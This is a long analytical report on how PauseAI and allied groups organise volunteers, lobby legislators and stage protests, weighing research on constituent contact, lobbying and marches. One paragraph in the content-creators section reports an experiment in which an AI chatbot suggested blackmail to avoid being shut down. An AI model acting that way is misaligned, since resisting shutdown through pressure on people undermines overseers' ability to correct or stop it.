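A new leader then needs something for people to do. PauseAI advises new groups to collect at least 20 signatures, start a monthly social event and choose one activity to do together, such as handing out flyers or writing emails. Its organising guide recommends finding a partner at the start and setting numerical targets. The targets in one sample plan are ten articles or letters in local newspapers, 50 phone calls and 50 letters to Congress.

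These targets are easy to count, but they measure mobilising. A group could reach 50 letters because one energetic leader writes to all her friends, then collapse when she moves away. To measure organising, a chapter should also count how many newcomers return for a third meeting and how many members have run a meeting.

National groups need more preparation. PauseAI expects them to coordinate local groups, lobby national politicians and, usually, set up their own legal entity. It recommends booking a venue a few months ahead for a launch event with good speakers, journalists and potential volunteers.

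### What volunteers do and how long it takes

When someone signs up with PauseAI, a volunteer from its onboarding team invites them to a one-on-one call and asks them to join a local group, start one or work in an online team. Local volunteers may write to newspapers, speak at other groups' meetings, plan events or contact legislators. PauseAI UK's local groups have fewer tasks. They give a standard talk about AI risk, lobby local politicians, advertise protests and help people travel to them.

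Handing out flyers is one of the easiest tasks to start with. PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* recommends taking at least 100 flyers and staying for a couple of hours, and warns that more people will refuse a flyer than accept one. Nathan Metzger, who describes himself as an introvert with high social anxiety, felt physically ill at the thought of talking to strangers. He went out alone anyway and needed about an hour to feel he knew what he was doing. To his surprise, he started to enjoy it.

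Leading a group takes much more time. PauseAI US has asked local leaders for 5 to 10 hours a week in one advertisement and 5 to 15 in another, *Volunteer Opportunity*. According to the listing *Local Group Leader*, leaders recruit volunteers, run lobbying campaigns, collect signatures and get to know local activists and journalists. The same listing says PauseAI US is active in 20 cities. If each city has one leader who works 5 to 15 hours a week, their combined hours equal 2.5 to 7.5 full-time jobs.

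Few volunteers give that much. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, estimated in 2026 that about 20 people spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably join an event when asked. Some of those 20 give less time in a month than a US leader working the minimum hours gives in a week.

### Why small groups collapse

A small group can end because one person gets a new job. Da Rui and Fournes admit that PauseAI groups have ended when one or two main volunteers moved away or became busy, and they compare a group's early growth to a random walk. PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 was unusually small, and Miller said this was because he had been busy and put much less work into it.

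A second leader makes a group much less likely to lose its leadership. If each leader has a 30% chance of leaving within a year, a group with one leader has a 30% chance of being left without any, while a group with two has a 9% chance of losing both, provided that they leave for unrelated reasons. Two leaders who are a couple offer less protection because they might move to another city together.

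Groups also shut down because volunteers get bored. PauseAI's guide warns against asking someone who enjoys organising protests to write newspaper articles, or the reverse. It also describes meetings that produce plenty of ideas but no plan, and suggests that each person name a task before going home. Some volunteers will leave no matter what the leader does, so the guide recommends recruiting all year rather than only at the start.

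These problems also occur outside AI campaigns. Germany has one of the most active effective altruism communities, yet *Start a minimal local group for passive outreach* reports that many major German cities had no group, or had one that was hard to find or seemed inactive in a quick search.

### A simple model of growth

Da Rui and Fournes call their plan for compounding growth "recursive organising". Suppose that a movement has N organisers, that each trains r new ones per quarter on average, and that a share d of organisers leaves each quarter. The number of organisers in the next quarter is:

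N × (1 + r − d)

The movement grows if r is larger than d. An organiser stays for 1/d quarters on average and trains r/d successors in that time, so the movement grows only if the average organiser trains more than one successor.

The table starts with 100 organisers, each of whom trains one new organiser a year (r = 0.25). The numbers are purely illustrative.

| Share leaving each quarter (d) | Average stay | Successors trained per organiser | Organisers after three years |
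|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 months | 1.67 | 314 |
| 20% | 15 months | 1.25 | 180 |
| 25% | 12 months | 1.00 | 100 |
| 30% | 10 months | 0.83 | 54 |
| 35% | 9 months | 0.71 | 28 |

If organisers stay for 15 months rather than 10, the movement nearly doubles instead of nearly halving. A leader would hardly notice the difference in any one quarter, because only ten more organisers in every hundred would stay.

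Growth also slows as organisers run out of people to recruit. Suppose that only K people would ever be willing to organise. As more of them join, each organiser meets fewer who haven't, so the formula becomes:

N × (1 + r × (1 − N/K) − d)

If the pool is 1,000 people and 15% of organisers leave each quarter, the movement grows by 7.5% in a quarter when it has 100 organisers and by 2.5% when it has 300. It stops growing at 400, even though 600 people in the pool are not organising, because new recruits only replace those who leave. After three years it has about 209 organisers rather than 314. If 20% leave each quarter, growth stops at 200 organisers.

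This version assumes that people who quit might come back. If they leave exhausted and never return, the pool of potential volunteers shrinks with each departure, and the movement eventually shrinks too.

Da Rui and Fournes think PauseAI is nowhere near the limit on how many volunteers it can recruit, because concern about AI is widespread and almost entirely unorganised. They are right that concern is widespread, but recruitment depends on how many people would give up several hours a week. Nobody knows that number, and it could be a tiny fraction of those who tell pollsters they are worried.

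The model also leaves out strangers who apply without knowing an organiser. PauseAI receives 200 or so applications a month, or about 600 a quarter. If 2% of those applicants became organisers, they would add 12 a quarter. In a movement where 35% of organisers leave each quarter and each organiser trains 0.25 new ones, those 12 would hold the total at about 120. The movement would look stable, but its size would depend on publicity, and it would begin to shrink when applications stopped.

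PauseAI could double that total to 240 by turning 4% of applicants into organisers instead of 2%, or by cutting the share who leave from 35% to 30%. Improving retention is probably cheaper, because those people are already trained.

Actual growth is hard to compare with any model because the groups mostly count protesters. Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled roughly every seven months, or grown by about 35% a quarter. A commenter objected that the 300 people counted at the February 2026 march included some who had come with Pull the Plug, and put the number asking for a pause at about 150. By the commenter's count, turnout rose from 20 to 150 in about two and a half years, doubling roughly every ten months, with most of the increase at the end. Miller thought 150 was a bit low but agreed that nobody should take the seven-month figure as exact.

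### Volunteers' own accounts

Several volunteers described their experience in comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal. One of them, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia, spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and left the first meeting confused and demoralised. New volunteers there now get sample emails, and an experienced colleague can accompany them. The co-founder works in IT automation, where success is easier to measure, and still feels unsuited to advocacy.

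The volunteer who left a software job for PauseAI learned about the risk from podcasts in 2025 but did nothing until January 2026, when a talk from PauseAI's first conference gave them some hope. They joined PauseAI's online community, then went to the group's Brussels conference in February, where they first met people with the same worry in person. By March they were volunteering full time. The leader of PauseAI's Spanish chapter, who joined in 2025, also attended the Brussels conference.

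These stories are broadly consistent with the research. The software developer joined PauseAI because of a recorded talk, but took the bigger step of quitting a job after meeting other volunteers in person. PauseAI also reports that about 80 people from 15 countries attended the conference, and that within weeks participants had founded a Belgian chapter and the German chapter had gained another full-time organiser. But people who travel to Brussels for a weekend of training are already unusually committed, and some of them might have founded chapters anyway.

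The accounts also come from people who stayed, commenting on a fundraising post. Someone who quit after two dull meetings had little reason to comment. A chapter would learn more by phoning people who have stopped coming and asking why.

### Whether money or people are the limit

Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI lacks money rather than willing people. In mid-2026, newcomers were arriving faster than PauseAI could take them in, though some chapters had room for more. If applicants wait weeks for a call, paying someone to make the calls could be excellent value. The French chapter, which has paid staff, launched ten local groups in about half a year. But Fournes had already spent much of two unpaid years building the chapter, so its paid staff may be a result of its strength as well as a cause.

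Miller's forecasts also suggest that money would help recruit volunteers. He gave PauseAI UK a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society if its funding and staff stayed the same, and about a 50% chance if it had ten staff. He counted anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at events, as dedicated. Miller, da Rui and Fournes were all raising funds when they made these claims.

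Andrews, Ganz and colleagues surveyed local groups and leaders of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, for *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010). They found that resources and a favourable setting mattered, but their main findings were about leadership and how groups ran themselves. PauseAI Australia is a small example of a chapter that can manage without much money. One of its directors said its volunteers would keep working if the global organisation had to stop for a time, although they would miss its support.

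Applying also takes far less effort than running a group, so 200 applications a month don't prove that PauseAI has enough potential leaders. PauseAI couldn't track how many people took part in its activities until its first Activoice campaign, and da Rui and Fournes's claim that people recruited by other organisers tend to stay still needs data to support it. A donor could ask how long applicants wait for a first call and how many of those called promptly are still active three months later. If applicants wait for weeks but most of those who get a call stay, PauseAI needs more staff. If applicants are called within days and still leave, extra staff would mostly be calling people who are about to leave.

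## Putting constituents and their stand-ins before legislators

A chapter that keeps its volunteers can start asking them to write to, call or visit their own legislators as voters. The campaign can also send a surrogate, someone who speaks for the cause in a constituent's place. A surrogate may know more about AI and be better at meetings, but a legislator learns less about her next election from a surrogate who can't vote in her district.

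### The ladder of contact

Campaigners usually rank forms of contact with legislators by how much effort they take. The League of Women Voters, an American civic group, puts office visits and town halls first, then phone calls, then emails.

| Contact | Effort for the constituent | What it shows a legislator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-click email | A minute or two | Someone in the district agrees with the campaign | The sender may barely have read it |
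| Personal letter or email | Perhaps 20 minutes | The sender has a reason of their own to care | Some letters will be clumsy or wrong |
| Phone call | A few minutes and some nerve | The caller will talk to a stranger about it | Little room for reasons |
| Meeting | Hours, with preparation and travel | The visitor cares a lot and can answer questions | Few people will do it |

Staff in the US Congress roughly agree. *Writing your representatives* describes a survey in which senior staff gave most weight to visits, then individual messages, then lobbyists, then form messages. Letters, emails and calls carried about equal weight, with calls slightly behind. Claypool, in *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence*, cites a survey in which 88% of congressional staff said personalised emails influenced their member, though only about a fifth of those said "a lot". Dickens doubts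 such answers, because staff are unlikely to tell a researcher that voters don't matter. Lobbyists have told him that politicians listen to lobbyists more than to constituents.

A personal letter also lets the writer show some knowledge, which helps when the legislator disagrees. The Conversation's *Contacting your legislator* describes an experiment in which elected local officials judged an imaginary email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer rated the writer lower on all five measures, including sincerity and understanding of the issue. Citing a study raised the rating for understanding without lowering the others. The Dreier Roundtable adds that research from a think tank the legislator already likes makes her more likely to act. A volunteer writing to a conservative sceptic about AI should therefore probably look for a conservative source.

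*How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) argues that a large number of messages used to show that voters cared, because it was hard to produce, and that easy emailing has removed this signal. Better wording can't restore the signal, because one-click emails would still be easy to send. In the paper's survey of state legislators, the volume of messages had no effect on how they said they would respond to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. If legislators act as they said they would, sending more emails could harm a campaign on a less prominent issue.

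### Experiments on contact from constituents

Two field experiments recorded how legislators voted. In the first, published in 2009, Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software sent supporters' emails to only one group. 50CAN reports that the emails had a significant effect on two pivotal votes. This trial found the 20-point rise in support from about three emails per legislator.

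Dickens says those emails were probably form letters, so even low-effort messages can work when few other people are writing. But the study included only 120 legislators. With 60 in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nine or ten points, so the true effect may be well below 20 points.

Bergan and Richard Cole tested phone calls in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). A consulting firm rang constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the firm connected them at once. The researchers randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65.

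The calls produced the 12-point rise in support, and legislators responded about equally regardless of their party, their gender, or how competitive their district was. Extra calls made no detectable difference, though the trial was too small to rule one out. Bergan argues that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators rarely hear from constituents about most bills.

The callers had not organised themselves, and many had presumably never thought about the bill before someone phoned them. The result is therefore good evidence for mobilising, but weaker evidence for spending years developing volunteers, unless those volunteers can do something a phone bank can't.

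Legislators can also learn what voters think without hearing from them directly. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. A later reanalysis claimed that the information had also influenced ideologically similar colleagues, nearly doubling the total effect. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew that claim after finding a coding error, but the correction does not affect Butler and Nickerson's original result.

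The New Mexico experiment supports the CeSIA commenter's view that a good survey could achieve some of what a movement does. But the survey has to be local, since a legislator can assume that her district differs from the national average. A survey can also backfire, because a legislator who learns that her district likes AI has a new reason to oppose a pause.

Not all research is this encouraging. Waggoner, in *Do constituents influence the work of legislators?*, examined the question systematically and answered "not really".

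### When lobbyists brought the information

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether expert information from lobbyists changed legislators' public positions. It found no effect in any of four experiments, conducted with three lobbyists in two American states.

The first experiment is the most relevant to AI volunteers. A passionate, well-connected disabled veteran who had once been an intern in the legislature met in person with 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed each on four veterans' bills. His briefings did not make legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills. A staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other legislators the same information, which raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points. Camp and colleagues suspect that legislators found the nonpartisan staff member more credible.

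In the next two experiments, a college's lobbyist emailed every legislator to ask for tweets supporting two education programmes. For each programme, a random half of the legislators also received a one-page research summary, so the experiments tested the effect of the summary rather than the request. In the fourth experiment, the president of a trade association emailed some legislators and not others, and nobody in either group tweeted.

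None of this contradicts Bergan's results, because the messages in his trials came from constituents. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment, by Alan Yan, in which a call from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, but some evidence suggested that calls from constituents had one. Unlike a briefing about a policy, a constituent's call shows a legislator that a voter is watching.

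The four trials are also limited because each lobbyist made contact only once or twice, late in a bill's progress, whereas lobbyists generally believe their influence comes from long relationships and shaping bills early. A rare trial of slower work tested community organising. According to 50CAN, researchers randomly chose towns in Minnesota and Wisconsin for a campaign against selling alcohol to young people. Over two and a half years, organisers held 1,518 one-on-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents. Police, shops and event sponsors changed their practices, but none faced pressures comparable to those on a national government.

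### When the issue is national, costly and opposed

Bergan warns that his Michigan result may not carry over to better-known issues. The anti-bullying bill got little press coverage, and the parties had no settled positions on it. He expects smaller effects on prominent, polarising issues.

One reason is volume. By Dickens's figures, each New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, so three emails amounted to one per thousand constituents. A member of the US House represents about 760,000 people and would need 760 emails on one bill to match that. Michigan's state representatives each have about 90,000 constituents, so 22 calls there would be equivalent to about 190 to a US House member. At these rates, PauseAI US's 5,000 calls and emails would cover between 7 and 26 of the 435 House members. This scaling is rough, because legislators may not respond in proportion to population.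 But members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so a dozen emails about AI would be easy to miss.

In the summer of 2019, Britain's People's Vote campaign wanted a second referendum on leaving the European Union. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports an experiment on 119,362 of the campaign's supporters whose members of Parliament (MPs) had not backed a referendum. The campaign emailed a random four-fifths of them, asking them to use its online tool for writing to an MP. Of those emailed, 3.4% wrote, compared with 0.1% of the rest. Stressing urgency or telling supporters that their MP disagreed made no difference on average, though past donors were more likely to write if told about the disagreement.

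The emails produced 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or about ten each. They were a cheap and effective way to get people to write. But a typical British constituency has roughly 100,000 residents, so this was about one message per 10,000 residents, a tenth of the New Hampshire rate. The researchers did not measure how MPs responded, and Britain left the EU without a second referendum.

Opponents can find constituents too. In *Giving Voice*, Hall recalls how effective the grassroots campaign against an indoor smoking ban was in Kansas, even though the science on second-hand smoke was clear. An AI company could bring a legislator the builders of a planned data centre, or small businesses that depend on its products. Their jobs or income would be at immediate risk, while a PauseAI volunteer would be asking the legislator to prevent something that has never happened.

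AI campaigners face another difficulty that the experiments don't address, which is that there is no bill for a pause. Bergan measured votes on legislation that was about to pass or fail. ControlAI's standard letter expresses concern about extinction in general, and a legislator can reply warmly without committing to anything. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite a British study in which 91% of emails to MPs got a reply, so a reply alone is weak evidence of support. Letters about a treaty would need to make a smaller request that a legislator can visibly grant or refuse, such as cosponsoring a resolution or asking a minister a question in public.

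### Volunteers who stand in for a constituent

Some people will write to a politician but dread meeting one. PauseAI Australia tells them that an experienced volunteer can go instead, whichever state they live in. In comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, a PauseAI Australia volunteer describes a supporter in Tasmania who got a meeting with their MP by sending a single letter. The supporter asked one of the chapter's founders to attend in their place.

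The founder could answer questions that the supporter might not have been able to. The volunteer who told this story once went to a first meeting where the MP's staff member opened by saying that frontier AI wasn't the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer had no good reply. Da Rui and Fournes think experienced volunteers can supply the worthiness in Tilly's scheme, while ordinary letter-writers supply the numbers.

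But a legislator who meets only the stand-in may conclude that the constituent didn't care enough to come. The veteran in Camp and colleagues' first experiment also had skill and good contacts, but these weren't enough. If possible, the constituent should attend, explain in two minutes why the issue matters to them, and let the volunteer discuss the policy details. If they can't attend, a short letter in their own words still gives the legislator some evidence that a voter is involved.

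Constituents also make it easier to get a meeting. 50CAN describes a laboratory experiment in which 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff filled in an imaginary diary. They favoured requests from constituents but gave no significant advantage to people linked to political action committees, which fund candidates. But in a later field experiment with 191 congressional offices, Kalla and Broockman found that "donors" got access more readily than ordinary constituents, even though the donors were not wealthy or well known. A meeting is also only a first step. The Dreier Roundtable calls a 15- or 30-minute meeting an easy way for an office to send someone away feeling heard.

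A stand-in may also present views that aren't the constituent's. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, and says that volunteers steer conversations with politicians back to extinction. If a constituent wrote about a data centre, a stand-in who spends the meeting on superintelligence isn't speaking for them. The chapter can avoid this by asking the constituent beforehand what they want the MP to hear.

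### Professors, clergy and lawyers

A strange claim can be easier to take seriously when respected outsiders support it. When PauseAI's German chapter published its statement calling for red lines, having 152 professors' names on it helped it get into a newsletter from Die Zeit, a leading weekly, and onto national radio. A politician who repeated its warning could point to the professors if colleagues laughed.

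The professors endorsed red lines, a milder demand than PauseAI's own. Respected people have reputations to protect, so they may sign only what their peers will tolerate. Fournes says Yoshua Bengio keeps some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to hold a middle position. This makes Bengio more useful to a cautious legislator, but PauseAI can't present him as a supporter of its campaign.

Clergy have a different sort of authority, since they can speak about what people owe each other without claiming technical expertise. The Congress of Christian Leaders has signed a joint declaration on AI, and Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI and human dignity. Neither shows that a visit from a local minister would change a politician's vote, and nobody appears to have tested the effect for AI. A minister who lives in the district would at least be a constituent, and probably knows several hundred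 others.

Lawyers can bring lawsuits as well as lend their names. After PauseAI's conference in Brussels, volunteers started a group of lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. A credible lawsuit would force officials to respond whether or not voters cared, though a weak one could lead a court to rule that governments have no legal duty to act on that risk.

All these outsiders make a legislator more confident in the claim but tell her nothing about how her constituents will vote. She may also wonder who chose the outsiders. A campaign can find 152 professors who agree with it without telling her how many refused to sign, so a survey of a whole faculty would be more informative than a list of supporters.

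### Content creators

Creators reach far more people than volunteers or professors do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects producing AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

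Creators also have audiences that AI safety groups would struggle to reach. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok about AI and work, says that about 70% of her viewers are women and that many belong to the African diaspora. She took part in the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California that required creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society.

A large audience may still produce few letters to any one legislator. If half of SciShow's 1.8 million views came from different American adults, and one in a thousand of them wrote to their representative, that would be 900 letters, or about two for each member of the House. Even the People's Vote campaign, which emailed supporters who had already signed up, got only 3.4% of them to write. To be useful to a lobbying campaign, a video needs a link that sends viewers to their own representative and records how many of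 them write.

Paying creators also causes problems. Viewers can recognise a sponsored episode if the creator says so, but they can't tell from one video that a fellowship set a quota for the creator's output. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to the technology. Undisclosed payments would support his claim and strengthen Leicht's warning that officials discount opinion they can trace to AI safety funders. Campaigns should ask creators to name the funder in the video, even where the law doesn't require it.

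Accuracy is harder to control. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. A legislator's staff could check that title against the paper and decide that the campaign exaggerates, and this risk grows as more people relay the message. Creators may also not believe the message. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the opposing view seriously.

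### The Brussels conference

PauseAI's most ambitious attempt to bring these groups together was a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, held after two days of training for volunteers. The Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář co-hosted it, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the keynote. Panellists came from four political families, and eight MEPs attended, along with aides and journalists.

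Eight MEPs are about 1% of the Parliament, and those who came, such as Saskia Bricmont, were probably the most sympathetic. The most concrete result was Brando Benifei's suggestion about the EU's code of practice, but PauseAI's organisers give different accounts of it. Da Rui and Fournes took it as a proposal to restrict AI development, while Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK says Benifei argued that the code could cover companies' internal use of their models. Restricting development would come much closer to a pause, but either measure would still need the Commission and the companies to act.

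Miller adds that several participants have since met their own MEPs to follow up. These meetings may prove more valuable than the speeches, because those MEPs heard from constituents who had just had two days of training.

### The AI campaigns' record

Nearly all the figures below come from the campaigns themselves.

| Group | Reported contact | Most visible result |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | 194 meetings; more than 5,000 calls and emails | Took part in resisting federal limits on state AI laws |
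| PauseAI's joint campaign on the India AI summit | Thousands of emails in 14 countries | A test of its email tool, Activoice |
| PauseAI Germany | More than 40 members of the Bundestag briefed | Statement signed by 152 professors |
| PauseAI UK | Briefing note sent to all MPs before a debate | One MP tabled an amendment it proposed |
| ControlAI | More than 400 lawmakers briefed | Public support from more than 125 British lawmakers |

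PauseAI US's count of calls could be too low or too high. The group explained in a fundraising appeal that it tracked calls through a Google form, so it missed callers who didn't fill one in and had to trust those who did. It wanted $10,000 for software that would record calls automatically. In the same appeal, it credited 500 calls with helping to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, but 99 senators opposed the 2025 moratorium, so a few hundred calls are unlikely to have decided that vote.

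Meetings are better evidence of commitment, but a single event can produce many of them. For its April 2026 conference in Washington, PauseAI US planned to train participants for a day and then send them to the offices of their own representative and both senators. Fifty people from different states could hold 150 meetings this way in two days. A better measure of commitment is how many of those offices hear from the same constituent again. An employee says the group's priority is now to get volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts, where they can return without having to fly.

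Activoice lets each PauseAI chapter choose which politicians to target, but staff who receive dozens of its emails in the same week may well recognise that they came from the same tool. A chapter could use the emails to find people worth phoning, and invite everyone who sends one to a meeting with the politician they emailed.

PauseAI Germany works more like a professional lobby. One of its leaders handles relationships with politicians, so that politicians know whom to ask about the group's positions, and the chapter cooperates closely with ControlAI. PauseAI UK screened a documentary in Parliament, and Miller recalls that two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff attended. But Miller believes that three MPs used the group's notes in a debate on AI safety in December 2025, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled its amendment to a cyber security bill. Tabling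 an amendment takes more work than signing a statement, although most amendments fail.

ControlAI has the strongest record of public commitments. Its briefers are paid and repeat the same conversation until they are good at it. They succeeded with about half of the British lawmakers they briefed, which seems to conflict with Camp and colleagues' finding that lobbyists' information changes nothing. This may be partly because ControlAI asks for a statement of concern, which is much easier for a lawmaker than opposing her party on a bill. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are also likely to be more open to the argument. Still, few of them would have publicly opposed superintelligence if nobody had asked, so the briefings probably caused many of the signatures, though it is unknown whether briefings would change a vote.

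The campaigns could find out more cheaply than most researchers could. Bergan's New Hampshire trial needed little more than a pending bill and software that sent supporters' emails to some legislators and not others, and Activoice already lets chapters choose their targets. PauseAI US and ControlAI could pick an AI bill in a state legislature and randomly divide the legislators into four groups. One group would get constituents' emails, another a professional briefing, another both, and the last neither. One legislature might be too small to give a clear answer, but American states now consider so many AI bills that the campaigns could repeat the trial several times a year.

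## Choosing between marches and disruption

A letter reaches one legislator, while a protest can also reach her voters and the press. Campaigners can hold a lawful march or disrupt something, such as by blocking a company's doors. A small march is easy to ignore. Disruption can win attention for a handful of people, but it may also turn the public against them. The evidence on marches is better than that on disruption, though most of it comes from movements far larger than this one.

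### Rain and the Tea Party

People tend to protest where many of their neighbours already agree with them, so a big rally may not be the cause of the vote that follows it. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009, the day US tax returns are due, the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in 542 counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. Rain kept some people at home. After adjusting for how often it rains in each place in April, the researchers could compare wet counties with dry ones almost as if the rain had been assigned at random.

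In the November 2010 congressional elections, the share of the population voting Republican was about one percentage point higher in counties where the rally had stayed dry. Votes for Democrats hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out extra Republicans rather than converted Democrats. The researchers estimated that each additional protester led to about 12 more Republican votes, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 21. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

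To check the method, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rain on other April days from 1980 to 2008 and found no combined effect as large. The figure of 12 votes may still be too high, because rain also cut newspaper coverage of the Tea Party that week by 20% to 25%. Some of the extra votes may have come from greater coverage rather than larger crowds.

The results also suggest that the rallies worked partly by drawing people into lasting activism. The effect didn't fade as legislators got better information, as it should have if they had simply read the crowds as a sign of what voters wanted. Places with dry weather on the day of the rally went on to have more activists, bigger rallies the next year and more donations. Other researchers who interviewed Tea Party members found that the founders of local groups had often met at a rally. Similarly, students in the Hong Kong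 experiment kept protesting if they had made friends through protesting.

An AI chapter that copies the Tea Party should therefore plan the meeting after the march as carefully as the march itself. It should not expect the same 12 votes per marcher, because Tea Party crowds averaged 815 people per county and the supporters they inspired could vote for a Republican. Very few voters have a candidate who promises to negotiate a pause.

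### Dickens's doubts about the research

In *Do protests work?*, Dickens (2025) reviewed the Tea Party study and four others that used weather in a similar way. He excluded laboratory experiments, because people may behave differently outside the lab, and studies that showed only a correlation. He discloses a donation to PauseAI US and says he would prefer to find that protests work.

Another study covered the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. Where it rained that day, people supported environmental spending less years later, and babies born in the 1980s had more birth defects, which pollution can cause. Rain on other days had no such effect. Dickens trusts this result more than the one for the 2017 Women's March. Rain did not predict attendance at that march, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to pick a combination of weather measures that did. Dickens found no obvious mistake,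 but worries that the added complexity makes mistakes harder to spot.

He rejected a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests that tested nine periods in which rain should have made no difference to the presidential vote and found an apparent effect in six. Part of the problem may be that a single storm can cover dozens of counties, so data from 2,758 counties contain far fewer than 2,758 independent observations. Researchers who ignore this will be too confident in their results.

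Dickens combined studies of the Tea Party and Women's March protests and estimated that when an extra 1% of the population protested, the vote share of the candidates they favoured rose by about 12 points. When he supposed that for each study there was another, unpublished, that found no effect, the estimate fell to about 6 points, which chance could plausibly explain. He still put the probability that protests work in some contexts at 90%.

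All five studies covered large, nationwide protests in the United States. Grist mentions a German study in which the Green Party did better in places that had climate protests, but that may only be because climate protesters live near Green voters. Dickens also points out that movements this large can't have been asking for anything too far from mainstream opinion. A pause on AI is close to mainstream opinion among voters, about two-thirds of whom favoured one in a yes-or-no poll, but probably not among governments.

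### What politicians notice in a crowd

The weather studies can't show which features of a protest matter. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested Charles Tilly's four signals on 269 Belgian politicians, including party leaders and ministers. Each politician watched two invented television news reports, about a minute long, on a march for a fairer and faster asylum procedure. The researchers varied the reports at random:

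- **Numbers:** about 500 people came, much fewer than expected, or more than 5,000 came, much more than expected.
- **Unity:** the marchers had one clear message, or some of them were there about the war in Syria.
- **Worthiness:** the march was calm, or marchers broke shop windows and police made arrests.
- **Commitment:** another march was due the next week, or nobody had planned one.

The politicians then rated how important the issue was, how much they agreed with the marchers and whether they would act, for instance by asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points each signal added on a 0-to-10 scale. An asterisk marks results that chance is unlikely to explain.

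| Signal | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Unity | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

These effects are small next to the effect of the politicians' existing views. The model predicts an importance score of 9.4 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 3.0 for the least. But most of these politicians had presumably already made up their minds about asylum. Fewer politicians have firm views on superintelligence, so a march about AI might sway them more.

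The result for unity is a problem for broad coalitions. A march of people worried about extinction, copyright and data centres will be larger than a single-issue march, but a reporter could easily describe it as a crowd in which everyone came for a different reason. Organisers can reduce this risk by agreeing on one demand for the main banner and the speeches.

Size may also matter less than this experiment suggests. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* describes a trial in which 1,003 local politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests. Large protests mainly affected what their parties put on the agenda. This is good news for a small AI group, because keeping a protest peaceful is much easier than getting 5,000 people to attend.

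### Small crowds and a conditional pledge

Turnout at protests about AI risk grew between 2023 and August 2026, but from a very low base. The London figure for 2026 includes people who came with Pull the Plug.

| When | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels | A handful |
| Late 2023 | PauseAI UK | About 20 |
| Up to 2025 | Regular protests in San Francisco | About 25 to 40 |
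| February 2026 | London march | About 300 |
| April 2026 | PauseAI US at the Capitol in Washington | Close to 100 |

Even the London march was smaller than the disappointing march in Wouters and Walgrave's experiment. A small protest can still be worth holding because volunteers get practice and meet each other, but a legislator may conclude from the low turnout that hardly anyone cares.

The campaign behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has tried to avoid a small turnout with a conditional pledge. It asks people to promise to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same promise. Nobody has to travel across the country for a march that few others attend, and the organisers don't have to book anything until they know they have enough support. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its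 target.

A pledge takes seconds and a trip to Washington can take days, so many people who sign will not come. If 30% of 100,000 signers did, 30,000 people would march, a hundred times as many as in London. But Wouters and Walgrave described their small march as both small and smaller than expected, and reporters who had heard about the 100,000 pledges might call that turnout a failure. The organisers could protect themselves by announcing a much lower expected turnout, or by setting the threshold several times higher than the crowd they need.

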